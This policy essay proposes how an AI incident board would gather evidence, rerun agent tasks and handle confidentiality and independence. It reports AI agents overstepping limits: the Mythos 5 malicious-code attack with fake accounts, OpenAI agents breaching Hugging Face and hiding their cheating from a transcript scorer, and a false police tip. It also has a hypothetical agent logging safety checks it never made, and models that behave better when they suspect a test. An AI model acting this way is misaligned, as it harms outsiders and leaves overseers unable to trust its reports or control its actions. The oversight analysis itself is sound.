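*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: how the agent was built, the circumstances in which it worked, and flaws in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. To tell these apart, the paper proposes giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

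Activity logs cover everything that went into and came out of each part of the agent. The transcript is their main part, but a language model usually runs inside other software, called scaffolding, which assembles its instructions and carries out its actions. If the scaffolding drops an error message before the model receives it, investigators will need the scaffolding's log to find out why the agent carried on.

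The written reasoning in a transcript is becoming less informative to investigators as models become able to do more without writing anything down. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how people might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, its tests showed that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models in the tests had managed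 only six-minute problems.

System documentation includes the exact version of the model, its settings and a log of what the developer changed between versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator who tested the version from a month earlier might have found nothing wrong.

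Tool information covers what the agent could do, what permissions it had, and what each tool returned. The activity logs contain some of this, but outside companies hold the rest. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a September letter to OpenAI that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Anyone who examined only the message board on OpenAI's own server would have missed those posts.

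Training records are harder for outsiders to get. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They could read the model's full written reasoning, but they didn't have enough information about its training to explain the behaviour with confidence. Anthropic had that information when it examined four similar incidents in its own tests. It searched its training data and production models back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Training records are therefore necessary for some questions, but a board should not expect them to contain an obvious answer.

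Ezell and colleagues borrow from an aviation method that looks for causes in organisations and supervision as well as in the final error. Yet their list of evidence leaves out messages between managers, which an AI board would need to learn what targets staff were working towards and who had warned of trouble. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Internal messages are probably the only evidence that would show who knew about those incidents, and when.

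### Securing the evidence before it disappears

Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that information about an AI incident may be spread along the whole supply chain. Each holder has its own practices for deleting data.

| Evidence | Usual holder | How it disappears | What would secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Developer, deployer, or the firm that built the scaffolding | Routine deletion, or no storage at all | An automatic duty to preserve |
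| Exact model version and settings | Developer | The developer updates or retires the model | An order to keep a working copy, with supervised access |
| Training records | Developer | Staff leave, or delete intermediate versions | Subpoenas and entry to the site |
| Tool information | Deployer and outside services | The next transaction changes it | A duty to preserve that also binds outside services |
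| Staff messages | Developer and deployer | Chat programs delete them automatically | A duty to preserve, subpoenas and interviews |

Logs are the most urgent evidence to preserve. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a deployer discovers misconduct in a quarterly audit, the developer may already have deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. A law could require deployers to do the same, which would matter most where the developer stores nothing.

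The duty to preserve evidence should begin when anyone at a company suspects an incident, because a letter from the board could arrive weeks later. This is practical, as UK AISI showed when it stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour after staff raised the alarm about Mythos 5. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had gone beyond its task.

Preserving evidence does not ensure that anyone finds it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like its own and missed a set that also involved internet access. It noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This was an honest mistake, like Boeing's search for its fuel-tank study, and a party could make the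 same mistake in any investigation. A board's staff should be able to enter the site, run searches themselves and test samples for gaps.

Investigators can subpoena documents, but a working model is harder to obtain because it needs the developer's hardware and software. OpenAI's outside investigators, for example, could not run the main model from the Hugging Face breach. A board would need the power to order a developer to keep a working copy of the model, along with the scaffolding and settings from the day of the incident. If the model is dangerous, the developer could keep it encrypted and run it only on secure premises with the board's staff present. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend on-site access or special interfaces through which investigators can examine a model's internal workings.

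### A purchasing agent that records false checks

Suppose a bus company uses an AI agent to buy spare parts. Company policy requires the agent to look up each supplier's safety certificate in an industry registry and record the result. In one month the agent places 700 orders, skips the check on 210 of them, and records every check as done. A mechanic notices a brake pad with no maker's mark before anyone fits it, and her manager finds that the supplier has no certificate.

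The agent's instructions read, "Clear the backlog by Friday. The system will reject any order without a completed check." Nobody told it to skip checks or invent results. The registry allowed only 20 lookups an hour, too few to meet the deadline.

The parties would include the bus company (as the deployer), the model's developer, the registry, the mechanics' union, and the software firm that built the purchasing system around the model. The supplier would probably qualify too, because its product was involved. But if the police suspected it of selling counterfeits, the investigator-in-charge might prefer to leave it out and question it under the board's legal powers.

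A model behaviour group would study the transcripts and test the model. The developer and the software firm know enough to do this work, but the bus company probably doesn't, so the developer would have no informed opponent. The board could add an outside evaluator to fill that role. A deployment group, with members from the bus company, the software firm and the registry, would examine the instructions, the agent's permissions, the lookup limit, and a form that accepted "done" without evidence.

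The management group would ask why the bus company set the deadline and whether anyone had sampled the agent's records. It would also ask whether the developer had seen its model record false results before releasing it. The union belongs in this group because its members may have complained about bad parts months earlier. The two companies' members should know how approvals work there, but should not be the managers who gave the approvals.

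Winfield and colleagues describe a common way of thinking about such cases, in which each safety defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. The agent's conduct, the form and the missing sample checks were all holes. Investigators would want to know how much each one contributed, and they could run an experiment to test the effect of the agent's conduct.

### Rerunning the task

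The model behaviour group restores the agent to a point just before a skipped check and connects it to a simulated registry, so that nothing it does reaches a real supplier. The group then runs the task 200 times in each of four conditions, which combine either this model or another developer's with either the original instructions or neutral ones, such as "Process these orders under the purchasing policy." The bus company and the developer should agree on the neutral wording and on how to interpret the results before anyone sees them, so that neither can explain away a result it dislikes.

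Every rate below is hypothetical, and gives the share of runs in which the agent records a check it has not made.

| What the result suggests | This model, original instructions | This model, neutral instructions | Other model, original instructions | Other model, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions caused it | 30% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| The model caused it | 30% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
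| It took both together | 30% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Each added to the problem | 30% | 16% | 15% | 2% |
| The cause lies elsewhere | 30% | 29% | 28% | 29% |

In the first row, both models misbehave under the original instructions and mostly stop under neutral ones. With 200 runs, a rate of 30 percent is accurate to within about six points either way, so the gap between 30 and 28 could easily be chance, but the fall to 4 is far too large to be. The bus company should change its instructions. The developer would still bear some responsibility, because deadlines are a normal part of work and do not authorise false records. If models from two companies both respond to a deadline by lying, both developers have a problem to fix.

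The second row points to the model, since changing the instructions makes almost no difference and changing the model nearly eliminates the problem.

Mixed results are more likely in practice. In the third row, this model records false checks only when it has a deadline, and the other model hardly ever does. The question of which company was to blame then has no good answer, because either could have prevented most of the misconduct alone. A safety board could recommend both changes. In the fourth row, either change alone would cut the rate by only about half, so the board would need both.

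In the last row neither change helps, so the cause must be something that stayed the same throughout, such as the lookup limit or the form. The group would change those next. If all four rates were near zero, the group would have failed to reproduce the incident and could not conclude that the model was safe.

An instruction's position in a transcript can matter as much as its wording. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came last, but in 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. In the bus case, a policy the agent read at the start of the month might have lost its effect by the hundredth order.

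Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method on the AISI incident. They took Mythos 5's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools. It kept attacking in every sample, and in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack. A lack of information about the target therefore does not explain the behaviour.

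They also compared eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. On its face, this resembles the second row of the table, a fault in one model that its developer then largely fixed.

### When models recognise the test

Järviniemi and colleagues would not draw that conclusion, because the newer Anthropic models also much more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Its successors may behave better, or they may just be better at detecting tests.

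A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also take harmful actions more often, because it expects no harm to follow. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the simulated exercises that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their reruns of the real incident. Because the two kinds of suspicion can have opposite effects on the rate, investigators cannot correct for them by adding a few points to every result.

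AISI's December findings suggest that the problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarizes AISI's findings, says the purposes of oversight include understanding incidents after they happen and tracking agents in use. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

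A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

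In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

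Still, a fall from 34 to 7 is about as large as the fall from 30 to 4 that would have implicated the bus company's instructions. If the neutral wording sounded more like a test, the model might behave well for that reason alone, and the group would wrongly blame the deadline. A comparison between models could also mislead the group. If the developer's model recognised the simulation and the rival's did not, the developer's model would look safer even though it was at fault.

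Better simulations would help. UK AISI built one that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and in it models much less often considered that they might be in a test. Investigators could also report separately the runs in which a model mentions a test, though this would miss any suspicion the model did not write down.

The bus company's own logs would provide a check that the model could not mistake for a test, because they record real work. If the Friday deadline appeared only in the third week, the group could compare the number of false records before and after. Other things, such as the number of orders, might also have changed that week. But a rise in false records in the real logs that matched the rerun would be much better evidence than the rerun alone.

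### Where the experts would come from

The developer's engineers would have to take part, but their first explanation may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September, to its credit, it replaced that interpretation with a less flattering one, saying that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed and that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. A board that had accepted the July account would have fixed the test environment and overlooked the bias in the model's reasoning.

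Rival developers know the same techniques and could supply the second model for a rerun. Anthropic has already built a test based on parts of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face. But a rival gains if the other company's model looks bad and loses if its own model fails the same test. Its engineers would be most useful criticising an experiment's design before it runs, and they should not interpret the results. Microsoft objected to competitors on the Cyber Safety Review Board for much the same reason.

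Independent evaluators have the most relevant experience, but there are few of them. METR helped examine OpenAI's breach, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and is due to review AISI's, which is a lot of work for one organisation. Anthropic's terms look better than OpenAI's were. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information, and it has eight weeks, which can be extended by mutual agreement. But a board that relied on METR in every case would have nobody comparable to check METR's methods.

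Universities could provide people with no commercial interest in the result, as RAND once recommended for the NTSB. The *Incident Analysis* framework draws on decades of research into human error, and two of the three researchers who developed it were at Harvard. Academics are less likely to have worked on the largest unreleased models, so they might contribute more to the deployment and management groups than to the model behaviour group. Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation as still immature, so universities would also have to help develop the methods and train the investigators.

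Government institutes come closest to what a board would need. AISI can design reruns, compare models from several companies and read their full reasoning. But it needs developers' consent for early access. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

AISI also had a stake in the July incident, because it had deliberately left internet access on during the exercise. This was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared alongside AISI's own analysis. Under the NTSB's rules, AISI would have been a party to the investigation and could not have led it. Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, much as parties in an NTSB group do, but without a neutral chairman.

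An AI board could borrow experts from all these sources if it had enough permanent staff to supervise them. Those staff would have to choose the conditions for a rerun, search a developer's records and notice when an answer was incomplete. RAND found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and poorly trained for this kind of work. In the bus case, the board's staff would chair all three groups. The developer's engineers would explain the model, an evaluator would run the tests, and an academic who studies workplace error might be the best person to work out why nobody had looked at the agent's records for a month.

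## Confidentiality, public statements and independence in an AI investigation

Within a week, the three groups in the bus company case would hold material that some people want to keep secret and others want to read. The developer's training records would interest its rivals. The transcripts would show how an agent got 210 false records past a form, a method others could copy. Staff chats would contain mechanics' home addresses. A purchasing manager might have told an investigator that he knew nobody was checking the agent's work.

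### Sorting the evidence

A single confidentiality rule would suit some of this material badly. These are reasonable starting points for each kind:

| Material | Who sees it during the investigation | What the board publishes | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Board staff, and other parties only if a group cannot work without it | Whatever a finding depends on, after notice to the owner | Yes, with limits on who may read it |
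| Dangerous detail, such as a working attack | Board staff, and immediately the maker of the flawed software | The type of flaw, once there is a fix, but not the steps | Yes, in sealed filings |
| Users' private data | Board staff, who replace names with codes before the groups see it | Nothing that identifies a user without consent | Only for that user, or if a judge orders it |
| Candid staff testimony | Board staff, who give the group a summary | The facts it led to, without the name | Not the interview, but any document or fact it led to |

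The NTSB's practice on trade secrets would mostly work for AI investigations, since the board decides which secrets a finding needs and warns the owner before publishing them. The board would have to be strict about what counts as a secret. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from its outside investigators' report, a much broader category than trade secrets. The board would have to decide, for example, whether to protect the prompt that gave the agents their task in the Hugging Face breach. Both main reports on the breach describe the prompt but neither releases it, as Casar (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI. Such a prompt is equivalent to an order given to a flight crew, and its commercial value is probably small.

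Publishing dangerous details is a bigger problem in AI investigations than in aviation, where a drawing of a cracked valve wouldn't help anyone crash another plane. AI models may also read the reports, which aviation investigators never had to consider. The agents in the Hugging Face breach disguised their cheating because a published paper had led them to expect a scorer that read transcripts. If a board explained exactly how agents falsified their logs, it might teach the next generation of models to do it better.

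### Whether protection produces candour

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those facts to prevent similar failures, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove what the company knew.

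The usual argument for protection is that people say more when nobody can use their words against them, which is plausible for individuals. For example, on-call staff at OpenAI advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the test. If a manager had told one of them that interrupting runs was expensive, that would be an important cause, but the employee could lose their job or have to testify in court after admitting it.

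The case is weaker for companies. Microsoft answered the cyber board's questions without immunity, and the FAA and the Army gave the NTSB evidence that counted against them. Boeing said its fuel-tank study was missing because of a poor search, not fear of lawsuits. The telecommunications companies in the Salt Typhoon case preferred to confide in criminal investigators rather than CISA. Those investigators were pursuing the hackers, not the companies, but the preference suggests that who receives the information can matter as much as formal protection.

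Broad protection would also hurt people with valid claims. A company could give the board every damaging document and then tell a court that the documents had become protected. So the law should protect the interview but not the documents and facts discussed in it, much as England's health investigators protect what a nurse tells them but leave the patient's chart available. Hugging Face could still demand the June 27 alert and the messages about it, and could call the employee to testify about the same events. Prosecutors could do the same, but could obtain the interview only if the witness had lied to the board.

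Lawsuits can also improve safety, because a developer that expects to pay for foreseeable failures has a reason to prevent them. Hoefer lists courts and insurers among those who could use a factual record to tell foreseeable failures from new ones and see which precautions work.

### OpenAI's parallel inquiries

Nobody has set such rules for the Hugging Face breach, although a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several state attorneys general are investigating it. By early November, California's attorney general had served an investigative subpoena and Florida's had asked a court for a temporary injunction, according to documents that Nguyen and colleagues link to. Anything an OpenAI engineer tells one investigator may reach another, so the company's lawyers have good reason to vet every answer.

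Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on August 10 with questions and a request for the logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 and referred him to material that was already public, including its Black Hat presentation and the METR and Redwood report. Two days later Casar called the reply insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, and asked for full answers by September 15.

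Casar asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training and tests, and whether staff had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, as reported. He also asked how the company had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had overstepped its limits. A safety board would want to establish most of these facts itself. None of them is a trade secret in any ordinary sense, and a count of incidents would not help a hacker.

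The congressman's request for the logs was too broad. Raw logs could expose stolen credentials, Hugging Face's private data and working methods of attack. A board would read all the logs and publish extracts. The owners of the stolen data should be the first to learn what became of it. The congressman can fairly ask whether OpenAI should keep pursuing AI that improves itself, but a safety investigator has no special authority to answer that question.

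OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to withhold the logs but not the counts. Casar could not compel disclosure, because a member of Congress acting alone has no subpoena power. The bodies that have that power are mostly concerned with whether somebody broke the law.

### Who should go first

A safety board should have first access to evidence that changes or disappears, but it should not make everybody else wait for its final report. For perhaps the first 60 days, it could control the copying of logs, the testing of models and the first interviews. After that, it would give other agencies copies of the logs and documents, but not its interview notes.

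Even this limited priority would have gaps. It would cover the FTC, but a statute could not realistically hold back a Senate subcommittee, because Congress has its own power to investigate. It would bind state attorneys general only if Congress wrote that into the law, which they would fight. Victims would also lose some time, which is a reason to keep the period short.

The NTSB gives up its priority in an investigation when the US Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional criminal act. An AI law should make this test clearer by specifying that the intention must be a person's. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the board would have kept its priority. If a hacker had deliberately directed the agents to attack the company, the FBI would have taken over.

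### A silence rule with exceptions

A party to an NTSB investigation can expect to say almost nothing for a year. An AI developer that followed that rule could harm people, because victims may not know that anything has happened. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police the false tip about a homicide. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police criticised the delay. If the company had needed a board's approval first, the delay would have been longer. Developers should be free to warn victims immediately, as long as they send the board a copy and only cover what happened, what was exposed and what the victim should do.

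Investors also have a claim to information. Anthropic has filed to go public, and a company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about material risks. Companies already listed in the United States generally have four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material. The silence rule would have to allow any disclosure that the law requires, but the board could ask to see the text beforehand and insist that it stick to facts. For example, a company could say that its agents entered another company's systems, which investors need to know, but not that it had fixed the cause, if nobody had yet established that.

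Confidentiality rules are harder to write for safety research. A strict silence rule would have blocked both Anthropic's July explanation of its models' attacks on real targets and the less flattering explanation that replaced it. This would have kept a misleading account from the public, but other developers would have waited months for a useful correction. One compromise would let a developer publish tests of its own models at any time, provided it used no evidence from the groups and drew no conclusions about the incident. A paper on the incident itself would need the board's approval, and the board would have to decide within about two weeks.

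The board could also shorten the silence by publishing its factual reports in stages. Developers replace models so quickly that the model under investigation might be off the market before a year of silence ended, and customers of the next model would want to know whether it has the same fault.

### What a developer would mind losing

The NTSB punished Boeing by cutting off its access to the evidence. This penalty would matter less to an AI developer whose own servers hold most of the evidence. Expulsion would be an even weaker penalty, because it would free the developer to speak publicly, as it did with Tesla.

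Public correction might work better. If a developer made a misleading statement, the board could publish the facts the same day and notify the securities regulator. This would worry a company preparing to sell shares, because investors can sue over false statements. For a developer with no such plans, the law would need to impose fines that rise with revenue or take away the developer's chance to comment on draft factual reports. Without those comments, however, the board might miss an error that the developer would have caught.

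### Free speech and staff who want to talk

American courts rarely let the government forbid speech in advance. The party system partly avoids this limit because a company agrees to stay silent in return for a place in the investigation. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how far an AI board could restrict speech. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, but the paper remained free to publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that Florida could not stop a reporter from disclosing his own grand jury testimony after the grand jury's term had ended.

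A rule that covers only what a company learns from the groups, and that ends when the final report is published, therefore looks fairly defensible. A rule that stopped OpenAI from discussing its own logs would be much harder to defend, particularly if OpenAI had never agreed to be a party. This limits what a compulsory scheme could do, because the board could more easily force a company to hand over evidence than to stay silent.

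The rule should bind the developer, its spokespeople and the engineers it sends to the groups. Other employees could speak about what they knew from their own work, subject to ordinary trade secret law. If the rule covered the whole workforce, managers could cite the investigation to silence critics such as the three researchers OpenAI fired, who gave NPR an interview in October. The law should also forbid retaliation and let employees talk to investigators without telling their employer, since a witness may hesitate to criticise managers in front of a lawyer those managers are paying.

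### Members whom a president can remove

For half a century the NTSB was the obvious model of an independent investigator, partly because its statute lets the president remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but that protection has now failed both in practice and in court.

On May 5, 2025, Alvin Brown, a Democratic NTSB member and former vice chair, received a short email from a White House personnel official that ended his service immediately and gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The White House removed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board's spokesman after the Potomac collision, in March 2026. Before 2025, dismissals from independent agencies were extremely unusual, Fortune (2026) reported, but President Trump had also fired members of bodies that oversee railways, nuclear power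 and employment discrimination.

Brown sued, and Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that Congress had meant to give the board continuity, stability and insulation from political pressure. It also argued that the limits on removal were constitutional because the members' work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", terms from *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC members from removal at will.

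On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled whatever remained of that decision. The Court held 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, because they wield executive power and he must be able to control those who do. On October 31, Judge Dabney Friedrich applied the ruling to the NTSB. She held that its members also wield executive power and dismissed Brown's case.

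The board has shrunk. The Senate confirmed John DeLeeuw to Brown's seat by 50 votes to 45, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). DeLeeuw's term ends on December 31, 2026, though the law lets members stay until a successor arrives. Michael Graham, the vice chairman, announced that he would retire on October 2, just over three months after the Senate confirmed him for another five years. Ryan reported that his departure would leave the board with a bare quorum unless someone new joined in time.

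The removals have not visibly made the NTSB less willing to criticize the president's administration. Eight months after Brown's dismissal, its members blamed the FAA and the Army, both part of that administration, for the Potomac collision. But this is only one report, and outsiders cannot tell whether members left anything out for fear of being removed.

### Protection that might survive

*Slaughter* may allow the members of an AI board to be protected from removal if the board only investigates and publishes. The Court declined to define executive power fully, and cited an earlier case that had contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Friedrich's ruling makes this seem less promising, but it concerned the NTSB, which also decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. *Slaughter* treats such adjudication as executive.

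Fines would make a silence rule more effective, but a board that imposed them would have a weaker claim to be free of presidential control. The board would do better to refer serious breaches to the Justice Department and let a court set the penalty, although an administration friendly to a developer could decline to act.

Congress could also put the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. The idea is plausible, since GAO established what had happened to Boeing's missing study. But political pressure would then come mainly from committee chairs with strong views on AI, and the board might find it harder to get records from the executive branch.

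The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress can still require a quorum, as it does for the NTSB, or a supermajority vote that would need support from a member of the minority party. The Senate can also refuse to confirm replacements. These tools can stop a president from gaining control of a board, but they cannot ensure that it has enough members to act. With three members left, one more removal would leave the NTSB without a quorum.

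Permanent staff may offer more practical protection. The NTSB's members already leave all but a few of its reports to career staff. An AI law could let career investigators open cases, secure evidence and publish factual reports without a vote. This work could then continue even if the board had no members, though the board's findings would be delayed. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may also affect civil servants' job protections, so even permanent staff are not a guaranteed safeguard.

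### Money and former employers

A board that depends on yearly appropriations can lose staff when budgets are tight or when it angers people who influence its funding. A levy on the largest developers would be steadier if a fixed formula set the amount and the Treasury collected it, so that no company could pay less after a harsh report. The board would also need its own computing budget, because an investigator that planned hundreds of reruns on free credits, like those METR accepted from OpenAI, would depend on the donor's goodwill.

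Hiring creates harder conflicts of interest than funding does. The NTSB recruits from the companies it investigates because they employ people who understand aircraft. Graham was previously a top safety official at the manufacturer Textron Aviation (NTSB, 2026). DeLeeuw came from American Airlines, whose parent company owns PSA, the airline in the Potomac collision. He joined after the board voted on the collision report, but if he had joined earlier, there would have been a question about whether he should recuse himself.

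AI specialists often own shares in their former employers, and a single finding could change the value of those shares. The board should require new members and senior staff to sell them, keep people off cases involving a recent employer, and make them wait before joining a company they have investigated. Much stricter rules could exclude most of the people who understand the largest models. Six members of the Cyber Safety Review Board recused themselves from the Microsoft review, more than the full membership of a five-person AI board.

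### The government as a customer

Hoefer writes that in October the White House's task force chose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report incidents to the government. Michael's department also buys AI. An official who relies on a developer's model may learn of its faults sooner than most, but may also prefer to keep them secret to protect a military programme or the supplier.

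The Army was a party to the NTSB's Potomac investigation but had no say in the probable cause. A government agency that deployed the AI agent under investigation should likewise be a party and never the investigator. Secret military systems would still need a separate arrangement, because the public could not check the evidence.

### Who else gets a seat

Rival developers alone would not keep an AI investigation balanced. A competitor might welcome criticism of another developer, but every developer benefits if the board blames the customer's instructions, so deployers need strong representation. The garden-centre chain may not employ an engineer and could not spare one for six months, so the board should pay for independent technical help or let a trade association send somebody.

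Victims present a different problem because they may also be plaintiffs. The NTSB keeps families out of the fact-finding, but in an AI investigation a victim's role could depend on what the victim knows. Hugging Face's engineers had evidence about the breach that nobody else had, so they should have taken part in the fact-finding, but its litigation staff should not have. A customer whose order disappeared has little technical evidence but does have an interest in whether the investigators ask the right questions.

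The board could appoint an independent specialist to represent people like that customer. The specialist would read the evidence under the same confidentiality rules as the parties, put questions to the groups and file a public submission at the end, but could not work on any lawsuit over the incident. Outside researchers could serve on similar terms, paid by the board and free to publish their disagreements once the final report was out. Researchers like METR's would worry less about staying on good terms with developers if the board decided whether to invite them back.
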